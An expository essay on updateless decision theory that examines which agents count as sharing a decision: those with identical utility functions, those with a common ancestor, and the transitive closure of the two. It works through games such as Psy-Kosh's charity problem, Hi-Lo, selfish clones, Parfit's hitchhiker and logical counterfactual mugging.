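Agents who want exactly the same thing must rank gambles in the same order, as well as the outcomes themselves. Suppose two rescuers both prefer saving everyone to saving half, and saving half to saving nobody. The first assigns these outcomes utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and the second assigns 10, 4 and 0. An even chance of saving everyone or nobody is worth 5 to both, so the first would rather save half for certain and the second would rather gamble. Since most policies lead to gambles, the two could disagree about which policy is best.

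The test gives an equivalence relation. Every agent passes with itself (*a* = 1, *c* = 0). If B's utility function is a positive rescaling of A's, then A's is a positive rescaling of B's, with 1/*a* in place of *a*. Two positive rescalings in a row make another one, so the relation is transitive. A looser test that accepted nearly equal utility functions would not be transitive, because small differences can add up along a chain of agents.

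### Why nobody gains by leaving

The argument for linking such agents comes from a short LessWrong post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018). A joint policy assigns one policy to each player, and it is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own policy. The post points out that when all players have the same utility function, the joint policy with the highest expected utility is always a Nash equilibrium.

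The proof is short. If one player departs from the best joint policy while the others follow it, the result is another joint policy, so its expected utility is no higher. All the players calculate expected utility in the same way, so the player who departed hasn't gained.

Economists have known this for decades. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on teams and calls it obvious. The LessWrong post adds a way to use it. Its author had been telling people for years that UDT was unusable in real life, because finding every place where one's own algorithm runs requires proving detailed theorems about other people's minds. The post instead proposes following the simplest Nash equilibrium that gives everyone their highest expected utility, and continuing to follow it however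 one's beliefs change during the game.

The proof doesn't depend on how the other players make decisions. They could be humans, or AIs with completely different code, as long as they are rational enough to find the best joint policy and play their part in it. The agent cooperates because the others want what it wants and it expects them to act accordingly, whereas with identical programs it cooperates because its choice and the other's are the same choice.

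That expectation is still an assumption. The author opened the post by writing that UDT "doesn't really need the assumption" that others use it too, but later agreed with a commenter's suggestion that players are *justified in assuming* this, while admitting to being very unsure about the whole idea.

The proof also requires the players to agree about probabilities, which isn't part of the test. Two doctors may both want to save as many patients as possible and have identical utility functions, but if they started with different opinions about which of two drugs works, they will disagree about which joint policy has the highest expected utility. Each may then expect to do better by departing from the policy the other prefers. The argument therefore requires that the players share a prior, or at least that their priors agree about everything that affects the choice.

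### Pressing the right button

The comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* include a game that shows why the players need to choose whole policies. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. They each win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does.

The author analysed this game using a version of UDT that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1. A UDT1 agent in her place looks for a proof that if every instance of it that receives this instruction presses button 1, the prize will be a particular amount. No such proof is available, because Bob may have received the other instruction, and the prize depends on what he does with it. UDT1.1 gets round this by comparing the four possible mappings from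 instructions to buttons. If the experimenter picks each instruction with a separate toss of a fair coin, they are worth:

| Mapping that both players follow | Average prize for each |
| --- | --- |
| Press the button named | $500 |
| Press the other button | $0 |
| Always press button 1 | $175 |
| Always press button 2 | $175 |

The $175 comes from a one-in-four chance that both instructions match the button and a one-in-two chance that only one does. Obeying is best no matter how the experimenter picks the instructions, because no outcome pays more than $500.

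Another participant doubted that the game needed UDT1.1, because obeying is worth $400 more than disobeying if the other player obeys and $100 more if the other player doesn't. Alice should therefore obey unless she thinks that her obeying makes Bob less likely to. This argument is correct, and a causal decision theorist would have no trouble with the game. UDT1 gets stuck only because it requires a proof about instances with the same input. It might succeed if it used a looser "mathematical intuition" instead of proofs, depending on what that intuition implied about Bob.

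The game also raises the question of whether the test should compare utility functions over all possible outcomes or only over those the game can produce. If Alice cares only about her own winnings and Bob only about his, their utility functions are very different over all possible outcomes. But they always win the same amount in this game, so if each wants to win as much as possible on average, they rank every gamble the game can produce in the same way. The Nash argument requires only this agreement. If the test does too, two selfish strangers are linked in the button game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The relation is still an equivalence relation within each problem, but which agents it links can change from one problem to another.

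### Ten people and a charity

In a problem by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, updating on the evidence seems to make a group with a shared goal choose badly. Ten people who all want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". On tails, nine of them become deciders. The organiser tells each person only whether they are a decider, then asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "nay", the charity gets $700. If they all say "yea", it gets $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

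Before the toss, a plan to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550, and a plan to say "nay" is worth $700. So the group should plan on "nay". Suppose you then learn that you are a decider. You were nine times as likely to be one on tails as on heads, so the probability of tails rises from 50% to 90%. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which is better than $700. Every decider can do the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average.

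The update to 90% is correct. The trouble is with what the $910 figure assumes about the other deciders. There are two ways to fill in their choices:

| | Other deciders would say "nay" | Other deciders would say "yea" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You say "nay"** | $700 | $70 |
| **You say "yea"** | $10 | $910 |

These are averages after the update. If the others would say "nay", your "yea" earns $100 in the 10% of cases where you are alone, and nothing otherwise, because you disagree with the others. So a decider who expects the others to stick to the plan should stick to it too, even after updating. Saying "yea" is tempting when you compare $910 with $700, the two cells on the diagonal, as if your choice changed everybody's answer at once.

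If it does change everybody's answer, you are choosing a policy for the whole group, and weighting the outcomes by the 90% is wrong. Compared with "nay", "yea" gains $300 on tails and loses $600 on heads. The charity gains the $300 only once, but nine people each count it as the result of their own decision, while only one person counts the loss on heads. Over ten games with heads and ten with tails, the charity receives $11,000 if deciders say "yea" and $14,000 if they say "nay". *SUDT* treats the problem as a type of counterfactual mugging, since the deciders must give up something in the world that now looks more likely for a larger gain in the other.

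The ten people needn't be copies of each other, or know anything about each other's reasoning except that everyone will look for the plan that helps the charity most. In this respect the shared-goals test is better than searching for matching programs, which would require knowing something about all ten brains.

### Stuck in a worse equilibrium

The bottom right-hand corner of the charity table is a second equilibrium. If the others have all settled on "yea", a decider who says "nay" reduces the expected donation from $910 to $70. A commenter raised this case against *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. If the others will all give the same answer, a decider should say "nay" only if the probability that their answer is "nay" is above about 55%. So even though everyone wants the same thing and can see that $700 is better than $550, a decider who doubts that the others will say "nay" has a good reason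 to say "yea".

Another game from the same discussion, which game theorists call Hi-Lo, has no coin and no instructions. If Alice and Bob both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. Almost everyone presses button 2, but Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory can't explain why. Alice should press button 2 if she expects Bob to, but Bob should press it only if he expects Alice to, so the reasoning is circular and gives neither of them a reason to press it.

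Alice can't break the circle by treating Bob's choice as a coin toss. Button 2 would then be worth $100 and button 1 only $50, so she would press button 2. But Bob can predict this and would certainly press button 2 himself, which contradicts her assumption. Making the players less selfish doesn't help either, because their goals in Hi-Lo are already identical. Gold and Colman give each player a utility function that is a weighted sum of both players' winnings. Since the winnings are always equal, no choice of weights changes the payoffs, and both equilibria remain.

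Gold and Colman's own solution is *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and then does their part in it. UDT1.1 works in a very similar way. Team reasoning works if both players know that they both reason this way, which again is a fact about their methods that doesn't follow from their goals. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that rationality alone requires a person to think as a member of the team.

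Even one agent with one goal can get stuck like this. A comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) describes a variant of the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver passes two identical junctions and can't remember at either whether they have already passed the other. Turning off at the first junction is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving straight through both is worth 2. The driver should obviously go straight on at both. But if their policy is to turn off, they can be sure they are at the first junction, and they expect that going straight on just this once would lead them to turn off at the second and get 0. Turning off therefore looks right to a driver who already has that policy. Small changes to the policy don't help either. If the driver goes straight on with probability *p* at each junction, the average value is 1 − *p* + 2*p*², which is below 1 for any *p* between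 0 and one half.

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) proves a general result about such cases, covering agents who act only on their current observation and reason causally, with probabilities that favour situations where that observation occurs more often. Such an agent never sees a reason to deviate from the best policy, but it may also see no reason to deviate from a worse one, for the same reason that a team can have bad equilibria. UDT avoids the worse policy at the junctions because it evaluates a change at both junctions together. When several people are involved, someone needs a reason to expect the others to make the change too.

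Exact ties are another difficulty. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same group. Two joint policies tie for best, and the taxis have to pick the same one. The rule "follow the simplest equilibrium" settles this if both taxis measure simplicity the same way, which is easier to guarantee if they run the same program and have different ID numbers.

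If the taxis are exact copies with no way of telling themselves apart, they can't follow either of these policies, since both must use the same strategy. The best they can do is for each to toss its own coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the other gets 1.5 whatever it does. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium in every game with a common payoff, as long as interchangeable players can randomise independently. They suppose that one player could gain by switching from that strategy to some action, and then let every interchangeable player switch with a small probability, say 1%. With two players, the chance that exactly one switches is 1.98%, and the chance that both do is 0.01%. If the probability is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from double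 ones, which contradicts the assumption that the shared strategy was the best.

If the taxis are copies without independent coins, they can only go to the same place, for a payoff of 1. Either taxi would raise the payoff by going elsewhere alone, but it can't, because the other would do the same. So the Nash argument doesn't explain why these taxis act together. The explanation has to be that they run the same program on the same input.

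### Almost the same goals

The proof relies on the players' utility functions being exactly equivalent. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of what can happen when they aren't. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and humanity wants it to be as good as possible. Each agent wants nearly what humanity wants, but its utility is the quality of the service plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if the parts are equally good.

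| Quality both choose | Utility for each | Utility for an agent that goes one lower | Utility for the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | (impossible) | |

At every level above 0, an agent gains 1 by going just below the other. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 instead of a possible 9. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning algorithms that use only an agent's own utility would also reach this equilibrium. Adding more quality levels can make the agents' goals arbitrarily close relative to the stakes. With levels up to 1,000, the bonus of 4 is tiny by comparison, but both agents still choose 0.

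This is consistent with a result of Emmons and colleagues, who show that the Nash argument holds approximately when players' payoffs differ slightly. If each player's payoffs are within ε of a common payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by leaving the best joint policy. In the quality game, leaving it gains only 1, well within that limit. But even a small gain is enough to make one agent move, which gives the other a small gain from moving further, and this continues down to 0.

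Small differences don't always do this. If the bonus were 1 instead of 4 (and 0.5 for a tie), both agents would get 7.5 at the top level, and an agent who went one level lower would get 7, so neither would move. More generally, the best joint policy remains an equilibrium if every deviation from it lowers the common payoff by more than 2ε. How close two agents' goals have to be therefore depends on the game, and only perfect agreement works in every game.

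### Selfish clones

A clone can fail the test even though it has the same program, memories and preferences as the original. In Schwarz's example, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years.

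Twinky and her clone would describe their goals in the same words, "as little prison as possible for me", but "me" refers to a different person in each case. Twinky's favourite outcome, in which she goes free and her clone serves ten years, is her clone's least favourite. Their utility functions over complete outcomes are therefore not rescalings of each other. The Nash argument also fails, since each would gain by confessing if the other stayed silent. Schwarz says that if they are rational, they will both confess and serve five years.

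*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* excludes the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, and treats the exclusion as a sanity check. Cooperating in that game requires detailed proofs about the other player to guard against cheating, whereas players with a common goal have no motive to cheat. One commenter, though, found it "a bit worrying" that the theory should leave out even a perfectly symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where the idea of sharing a decision with a copy is most persuasive. If Twinky and her clone are linked, it must be through something other than what they want, and the commenter proposes linking them through the person they both used to be.

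## Linking agents who share an ancestor, and joining the two tests

The day before the cloning, there is only one Twinky. Suppose she cares equally about the two people she will become, and knows that a machine will copy her overnight and the police will arrest both women in the morning. If both confess, they will serve ten years in total. If only one confesses, she will serve none and the other will serve ten. If both stay silent, they will serve two years in total. Twinky therefore wants both to stay silent, and would bind them to it today if she could.

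The second half of the 2018 proposal builds on this by putting two agents in the same reference class if they have a common ancestor, meaning an earlier agent from which both descend, by copying or just by the passage of time. An agent also counts as its own ancestor, so each prisoner is linked to yesterday's Twinky as well as to the other prisoner. Identical twins aren't linked just because they come from a single embryo, since an embryo has no beliefs or plans and so can't choose a policy for them.

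An ancestor's policy can assign different actions to its descendants. In an example from the same discussions, someone makes two copies of a person, then asks one copy to pay $10 so that the other can have $1 million. The copy who pays gets none of the million. But before the copying, anyone who cared about both copies would have wanted the copy asked for the $10 to pay it.

### Why a descendant should go along

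The commenter who proposed the test defended it by appealing to reflective consistency. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent following it would not choose to replace it with another. An agent that can rewrite its own code, and that expects to face a problem like Twinky's, will rewrite itself to follow the policy it now thinks best. The commenter saw little use in studying theories that AIs would abandon as soon as they could. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes the same case for counterfactual mugging. Ordinary expected-utility reasoning favors accepting an offer today to be turned into an agent that will pay tomorrow, so the commenter concludes that reflective consistency requires *full* updatelessness.

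That conclusion is too strong, because a causal agent has no reason to commit to paying once Omega has scanned it. So the argument links an agent only to descendants that split off after it had a chance to commit. Linking agents that split earlier requires another argument.

Having a reason to become a certain kind of agent is also different from having a reason to act like one. A rich eccentric might pay people to become someone who always orders the worse of two meals. Accepting could be sensible, but that wouldn't make the worse meal the right order. A person who meets Omega without ever having thought about such bargains is in a similar position. They may agree that they would have committed to paying if they had thought of it, and still ask why that matters now.

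One possible answer comes from the post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, which describes the same behaviour as cooperating with one's past self and treats this as a separate consideration from decision theory. On that view, a person pays for much the same reason that people keep promises. The post presents this as a way to make the same recommendations more palatable to people who find them absurd.

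### The traveller in the desert

The ancestry test can apply without any copying, as in the problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish traveller is stranded in the desert and will die without a lift. A driver offers to take them to town for $50, which the traveller can't hand over until they arrive. The driver can tell perfectly whether the traveller will pay and will leave them behind if not. Once in town, nothing forces the traveller to pay.

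A traveller whose policy is to pay in town survives and loses $50, while one whose policy is to refuse dies. Anyone still in the desert prefers the first policy. In town, the choice seems to be only about whether to keep $50. The ancestry test says that the traveller in town shares a decision with the traveller in the desert and should therefore pay. With a perfect driver, this policy gives nothing up. Nobody who would refuse ever reaches town, so the situation in which refusing saves $50 never comes about. (If the driver sometimes makes mistakes, some people who would refuse do reach town, and it becomes unclear which travellers to count.)

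Ancestry may not be needed here, though. The traveller in the desert and the traveller in town both rank being in town with the $50 first, being there without it second, and being dead last. If their utility functions cover complete outcomes in this way, the shared-goals test already links them. Ancestry makes a difference when the agent's goals change over time. Yesterday's Twinky wanted to minimise the total time in prison, while each of today's prisoners wants to go free at the other's expense.

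But the ancestor's wishes also have the least influence here. If either prisoner could rewrite herself this morning, she would delete yesterday's plan. If anything keeps them both silent, it is the decision theory they inherited. If yesterday's Twinky followed UDT and the machine copied her faithfully, both prisoners still follow it, and each has good reason to expect the other to stay silent. If one of them has converted to causal decision theory overnight, they still share an ancestor, but the other can no longer count on her to stay silent.

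### Ancestors who never existed

Armstrong reasons similarly about consistency over time. He holds that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later self doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. He applies this principle to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

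Suppose Beauty only wants to raise money for a cause, so that it doesn't matter to her which waking earns it. If she always buys at a price of £*x*, she buys twice on tails and once on heads, and her expected profit is

> ½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive when *x* is below £2/3, so on Sunday Beauty would want to buy at any such price, and the principle lets her commit to doing so. A commitment made on Sunday can bind her on both Monday and Tuesday because she will remember it on both days, whereas by Tuesday she would have forgotten one made on Monday.

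The exception for different preferences excludes selfish copies, such as Twinky and her clone, from the ancestry test, even though the test was supposed to add them. Armstrong needs a separate principle for them, under which agents should decide alike in any two situations with the same set-up, possible joint decisions and payoffs for each agent. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object, and suggests that selfish agents might see the principle as a deal that they would all like everyone to follow.

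In another version of the problem, no Beauty exists beforehand who could commit to anything. A machine creates one Beauty on heads and two on tails, in separate but identical rooms. He applies a principle he calls *irrelevant outside details*, under which identical agents facing identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide in the same way however the situation arose. The newly created Beauties should therefore act as if a Sunday Beauty had existed, and buy at any price below £2/3.

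To motivate this, he imagines that the original Beauty also forgets everything that happened before Monday but keeps her knowledge and preferences. When she wakes, someone offers to sell those memories back to her for just long enough to make her decision. It seems she shouldn't pay anything for them, since they contain nothing that bears on the choice, and the Sunday Beauty would certainly not want her to waste money on remembering Sunday.

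This is persuasive for identical copies, but it weakens the case for ancestry. If Beauties with no ancestor should decide exactly as they would have with one, then the ancestor isn't what links them. It only helps us work out which policy is best for everyone in their position, and an imaginary ancestor does that just as well. The principle applies only to identical agents, so it doesn't imply that all agents are linked because they *could* have had a common ancestor. But it does imply that real ancestry adds little unless the descendants have come to differ.

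For agents who differ, Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with each other. From a causal point of view, nobody should accept the brand, but a common ancestor would want all its descendants to accept every such brand they could find. No such brands exist, so he suggests commitments as a substitute. In this argument, agents who share an ancestor have a reason to create a link, but they may not already have one.

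### How far back to go

Everyone has many earlier selves, who knew different things and might have chosen different policies. The commenter suggested going back to the beliefs one held at a fixed moment in the past and keeping those. Choosing the moment is a familiar difficulty about priors, since it isn't obvious whether, for example, a person's belief that they are human belongs to their prior or is something they have learnt. The commenter thought such questions interesting but separate from the theory.

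The moment at which the agents freeze their beliefs can matter, however. Suppose two copies of an AI separate in March and have to coordinate in June. If both use their beliefs from February, they start from the same prior. If both use their beliefs from May, each copy's prior includes what it has learnt since the split, and they may settle on different policies. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raised the possibility that two UDT agents could fail to coordinate only because of the arbitrary moment at which somebody fixed their preferences.

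*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version of counterfactual mugging that suggests a better answer than picking a date. Omega uses a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. Omega first tosses the coin several times in front of the agent, then makes the deciding toss. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent up to $100, depending on what it predicts about the agent.

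Suppose the first ten tosses all land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 11/12, or about 92%. Paying is worth it only when that probability is below 10/11, or about 91%, so the agent should refuse if Omega asks only what it would do *after seeing these ten heads*. An agent that went back to its beliefs from before the demonstration would reach the same policy, since it would plan separately for each sequence it might see.

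In the other version, if the deciding toss lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged across all possible demonstrations. A plan to pay after ten heads then earns money in worlds where the demonstration went differently. Tails has a prior probability of one half, so for each sequence on which the agent plans to pay, it gains an expected $50 times the probability of that sequence and loses at most $10 times that probability. The agent should therefore pay whatever the demonstration shows.

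In both versions, UDT starts from the earliest prior. It acts as if it had learnt from the demonstration only when Omega's prediction takes the demonstration into account in the same way. So the agent doesn't need to decide in advance how far back to go, provided its earliest prior is sensible and it knows how the predictor works.

### A weak builder and a strong successor

The earliest prior may not be sensible if the agent had barely begun to think. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* deals with a case where an earlier agent has the same evidence as a later one but less computing power. Omega uses a *logical coin*, a mathematical fact that the earlier agent lacks the computing power to work out, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. An AI has to write a successor, which will face the mugging and hand any winnings back to its builder. The successor will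 calculate the digit, which its builder can't do.

The stakes are the same as in the original mugging, with an even digit in place of heads. The builder only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A builder that gives each possibility a probability of one half should accept the bet by writing a successor that pays.

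When the time comes, though, the successor will have a proof that the digit is even, so it will be giving up $100 for the sake of a world it knows is as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5. The post argues that reflective consistency seems to force an AI to keep a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after it has proved some of them false. Its author found this startling and asked whether there was a way to avoid it.

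One commenter replied that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is really odd, there may be no answer to what the successor would have done after verifying that it was even, because a working successor would have found that it was odd. The author agreed that Omega has to reason about an impossible world just as the agent does. Participants also considered letting Omega compare proof lengths. If "if the digit is even, the successor pays" is much easier to prove than "if the digit is even, the successor doesn't pay", Omega predicts payment. But there might be a very short proof of what the digit is, and another participant asked why the agent should lose out because of that.

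A different objection is that calculating the digit differs from seeing how an ordinary coin landed. An agent that sees the coin learns which of several possible worlds it is in, whereas an agent that calculates the digit learns that some of the worlds it had been considering were never possible, so it has to value all its policies afresh. The commenter who made this point was unsure how to balance the earlier and later valuations but leaned towards refusing to pay.

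The answer also depends on what the builder could work out. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 workshop, says that an agent too "stupid" to compute the coin should agree to pay. A builder that already knew the digit was even would have no reason to write a successor that pays. So we again have to decide how far back to go, this time in terms of how much the ancestor had computed.

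The builder also sometimes wants its successor to use what it calculates. If someone offers the successor a simple bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit and bet on the right answer. One proposal handles both cases by letting the early agent think for a short, fixed time and then choose the program that will run from then on. It might choose a program that calculates digits for bets but pays in the mugging. However, if the early agent thinks too briefly, its probabilities may be so poor that it picks a terrible program, and if it thinks for too long, it will discover the digit and refuse a bargain it would have wanted to make. When several builders are competing, each also has an incentive to cut its AI's thinking time so that the AI can commit first.

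Any agent that gains computing power over time has the same problem with its later self that an AI has with a successor it writes. An ancestor facing an ordinary coin can write out in advance what to do in each case, so its descendants only have to look up the answer. But when the coin is logical, the ancestor has to hand control to a more powerful reasoner whose thinking it can't follow in detail.

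### When an agent would leave its successors alone

The argument from reflective consistency assumes that UDT agents wouldn't want to rewrite themselves. Demski and his co-authors try to prove this. They say an agent at one moment *trusts* an agent at another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. They look for conditions under which each stage of a UDT agent trusts the later stages.

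Their first result is about UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself with a soldering iron tonight so that it will pay Omega tomorrow. Under another policy, the robot only pretends to use the soldering iron and pays Omega anyway. The two policies look the same from the outside. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, both policies are equally good, so a UDT1.1 agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself. The theorem would fail without this condition, because the environment could reward agents for rewiring themselves.

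Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. A UDT1.1 agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so no stage of it has to trust another. But a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it reaches each situation, and its earlier self can't know what it will decide.

UDT1 chooses one action at a time, which is closer to this. They prove that it doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but they need much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and can't cause further modifications. The agent has to know that it will follow UDT1 later, though it needn't know which actions it will take. It also has to expect a later choice to be at least as valuable as the best option available. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Further conditions rule out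 coordination failures, such as two instances settling on the worse of two matching choices.

They call the limits on self-modification severe and leave open the case of an agent with limited computing power. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also treats it as an open question how the requirements for trusting successors would hold up when AI systems repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

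All these theorems use one prior and one utility function for every stage of the agent, so they support a link between the traveller in the desert and the traveller in town if the traveller's goals stay the same. They don't cover Twinky. Yesterday's Twinky would like to modify a prisoner who is about to confess, so in this sense she doesn't trust her own descendants.

### The proposal in full

The commenter's complete proposal has three parts:

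1. Two agents are in the same reference class if their utility functions are perfectly cooperative.
2. Two agents are in the same reference class if they have a common ancestor.
3. Take the transitive closure of the first two rules.

The first rule has its own justification, since nobody in a group with one shared goal can gain by leaving the best joint policy. The second needs no closure as long as every agent has only one parent, meaning one immediate predecessor. Suppose Ann and Bob share an ancestor, X, while Bob and Carol share an ancestor, Y. Bob's ancestors form a single line that includes both X and Y. The earlier one is an ancestor of the other, and therefore of Ann, Bob and Carol.

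This stops working if lines of descent can merge. Suppose an engineer combines the memories and plans of two unrelated AIs to make a third. The new AI shares one ancestor with every copy of the first AI and another with every copy of the second, but those two sets of copies have no ancestor in common. The closure puts them all in one reference class, including copies that never learn of the merger.

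Even without mergers, combining the two rules requires the closure. Ann may share a goal with Bob, and Bob may share an ancestor with Carol, while Ann and Carol share neither. The closure is the smallest equivalence relation that includes all the links the two rules create, so it only adds links. One could instead remove links. For the merged AI, this could mean grouping it with the copies of one parent and cutting it off from the copies of the other, but nothing about the merger determines which parent to choose. Philosophers face the same difficulty with criteria for when two things are identical. In *Closer*, De Clercq and Horsten note that the most natural criteria often fail to be equivalence relations, and they ask what would make one equivalence relation the best approximation to such a criterion. The 2018 proposal assumes that adding links is always the right way to repair the relation.

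### A possible person who links strangers

The first objection in the discussion was that the closure could put everyone in an infinite universe into a single class. Suppose Alice and Bob are strangers in different states, where a state includes everything an agent perceives and remembers at a given moment. An infinite universe almost certainly contains a third agent, C, who passes through a state indistinguishable from Alice's, loses those memories, and later enters one indistinguishable from Bob's. The critic argued that C shares an ancestor with Alice and also with Bob, so the closure links Alice to Bob.

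The commenter replied that an infinite universe doesn't give two people a common ancestor if they weren't cloned from the same person. This is right if an ancestor is a particular individual at a particular place, because C was never Alice, only somebody exactly like her. But UDT already treats agents who run the same program on the same input as making one choice. So C shares Alice's decision at first and Bob's decision later, and the passage of time links C's earlier and later selves. The critic can use these links to connect Alice to Bob without claiming that C descends from Alice.

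The critic pointed out that the universe needn't be infinite, and that C needn't exist. UDT takes account of possibilities that didn't happen, however unlikely they were. In real life, anyone who has to work out their situation from observations will give some small probability to all kinds of strange theories, and C exists in some of them.

In the rest of UDT, very unlikely possibilities have little effect, because the sum weights each world by its prior probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 reduces a policy's value by a hundredth of a cent. The closure has no such weights, so if a possible C is enough to create a link, a one-in-a-million chance of C links Alice and Bob as strongly as if they were twins copied that morning.

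### The jump at 99%

To avoid this, the commenter said that two agents must *certainly* have a common ancestor, and admitted that this creates a discontinuity for agents who are 99% likely to have one. A simple game shows how much money the discontinuity can cost an agent. Each of two selfish agents can pay $10 to give the other $100. They have a common ancestor with probability *q*, in which case both will make the same choice. Otherwise, neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's. Paying costs an agent $10 and raises its expected winnings by 100*q* dollars, so it should pay whenever *q* is above 0.1.

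| Probability of a common ancestor | Average gain from paying | If any chance creates a link | If only certainty creates a link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | −$9.90 | Pay | Refuse |
| 10% | $0 | Pay | Refuse |
| 50% | $40 | Pay | Refuse |
| 99% | $89 | Pay | Refuse |
| 100% | $90 | Pay | Pay |

An agent that insists on certainty loses an average of $89 when the probability is 99%, while one that accepts any chance loses almost $10 at the lowest probability in the table.

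It is also very hard to be certain about the past. The critic gave the example of a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories that forms by chance from the random motion of particles. Suppose Omega shows you how the coin landed and then asks you for $100. If there is any chance that you are a Boltzmann brain that formed a moment ago, already believing all this, you can't be certain that you share an ancestor with anyone who really went through it. Under the certainty rule, you should then refuse to pay, even though the chance might be one in a trillion and make almost no difference to the expected gain from paying.

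The critic wondered whether *believing* that one had the relevant experience might be enough. A Boltzmann brain with the right memories would then count as a descendant of whoever it seems to remember being. This rule would also stop the original C from linking Alice and Bob, because C has lost Alice's memories by the time it resembles Bob. But a stranger given false memories of being Alice would be linked to her, and a possible agent who remembers both Alice's past and Bob's would link the two just as C did.

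Finally, the commenter defended the proposal by limiting it to bounded problems, whose descriptions specify who descends from whom. Every theory has limits, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility doesn't apply to agents who can forget things and return to an earlier state of mind, as the absent-minded driver does. Similarly, the commenter said, a problem with even a tiny chance of more than one reference class falls outside UDT and belongs to game theory. The critic answered that von Neumann and Morgenstern state the limits of their theory, while nobody seemed to have stated UDT's limits outside that conversation.

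The comparison partly counts against the proposal. In ordinary problems with limited stakes, a planner who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of absent-mindedness usually loses very little, so expected utility theory is still useful slightly outside its official limits. The certainty rule leads to bad decisions as soon as it is applied outside its limits, because a one-in-a-million doubt is enough to break the link entirely.

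A more natural repair would be to apply the three rules separately within each possible history. In the game above, an agent would count itself as linked to the other in 99% of histories and unlinked in the rest, and it would pay. The possible C would link Alice to Bob only in histories that contain C, which would have very little weight. But the agent would also need to predict what the other will do in histories where they aren't linked. This prediction doesn't matter in the $10 game, since the other's payment in those histories is worth the same whatever the agent does, but it matters in many other games.

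### A stranger's goals in a clone's head

The closure can link the wrong people even when everyone is certain of the facts, and weighting by probability doesn't help in those cases. Suppose a machine makes two clones of Dana, who wants to save a valley from flooding. Someone then alters the second clone so that she wants exactly what a stranger called Victor wants, to build a dam there. The second rule links the two clones because they have a common ancestor, and the first rule links the altered clone to Victor because they have the same goal. The closure then links the unaltered clone to Victor, although they have never had anything to do with each other and want opposite things.

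Neither justification covers all three agents. The original Dana might have wanted both her clones to follow one policy, but she had no say over Victor. The altered clone and Victor can follow the best policy for building the dam because neither would gain by leaving it, but the unaltered clone would gain by leaving it at once. There also isn't an obvious policy for all three to share. If the unaltered clone loses exactly as much from a dam as Victor gains, any policy that is good for one is equally bad for the other.

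The link could also do harm. Suppose the unaltered clone and Victor play the earlier prisoner's dilemma for money, which each wants to spend on their own campaign. If she trusts the closure, she cooperates, expecting him to do the same. Victor may never have heard of the proposal, and if he defects, he gets 5 and she gets 0. If altering a clone did create such a link, Victor would have an incentive to copy his opponents and alter the copies, so that the originals would cooperate with him.

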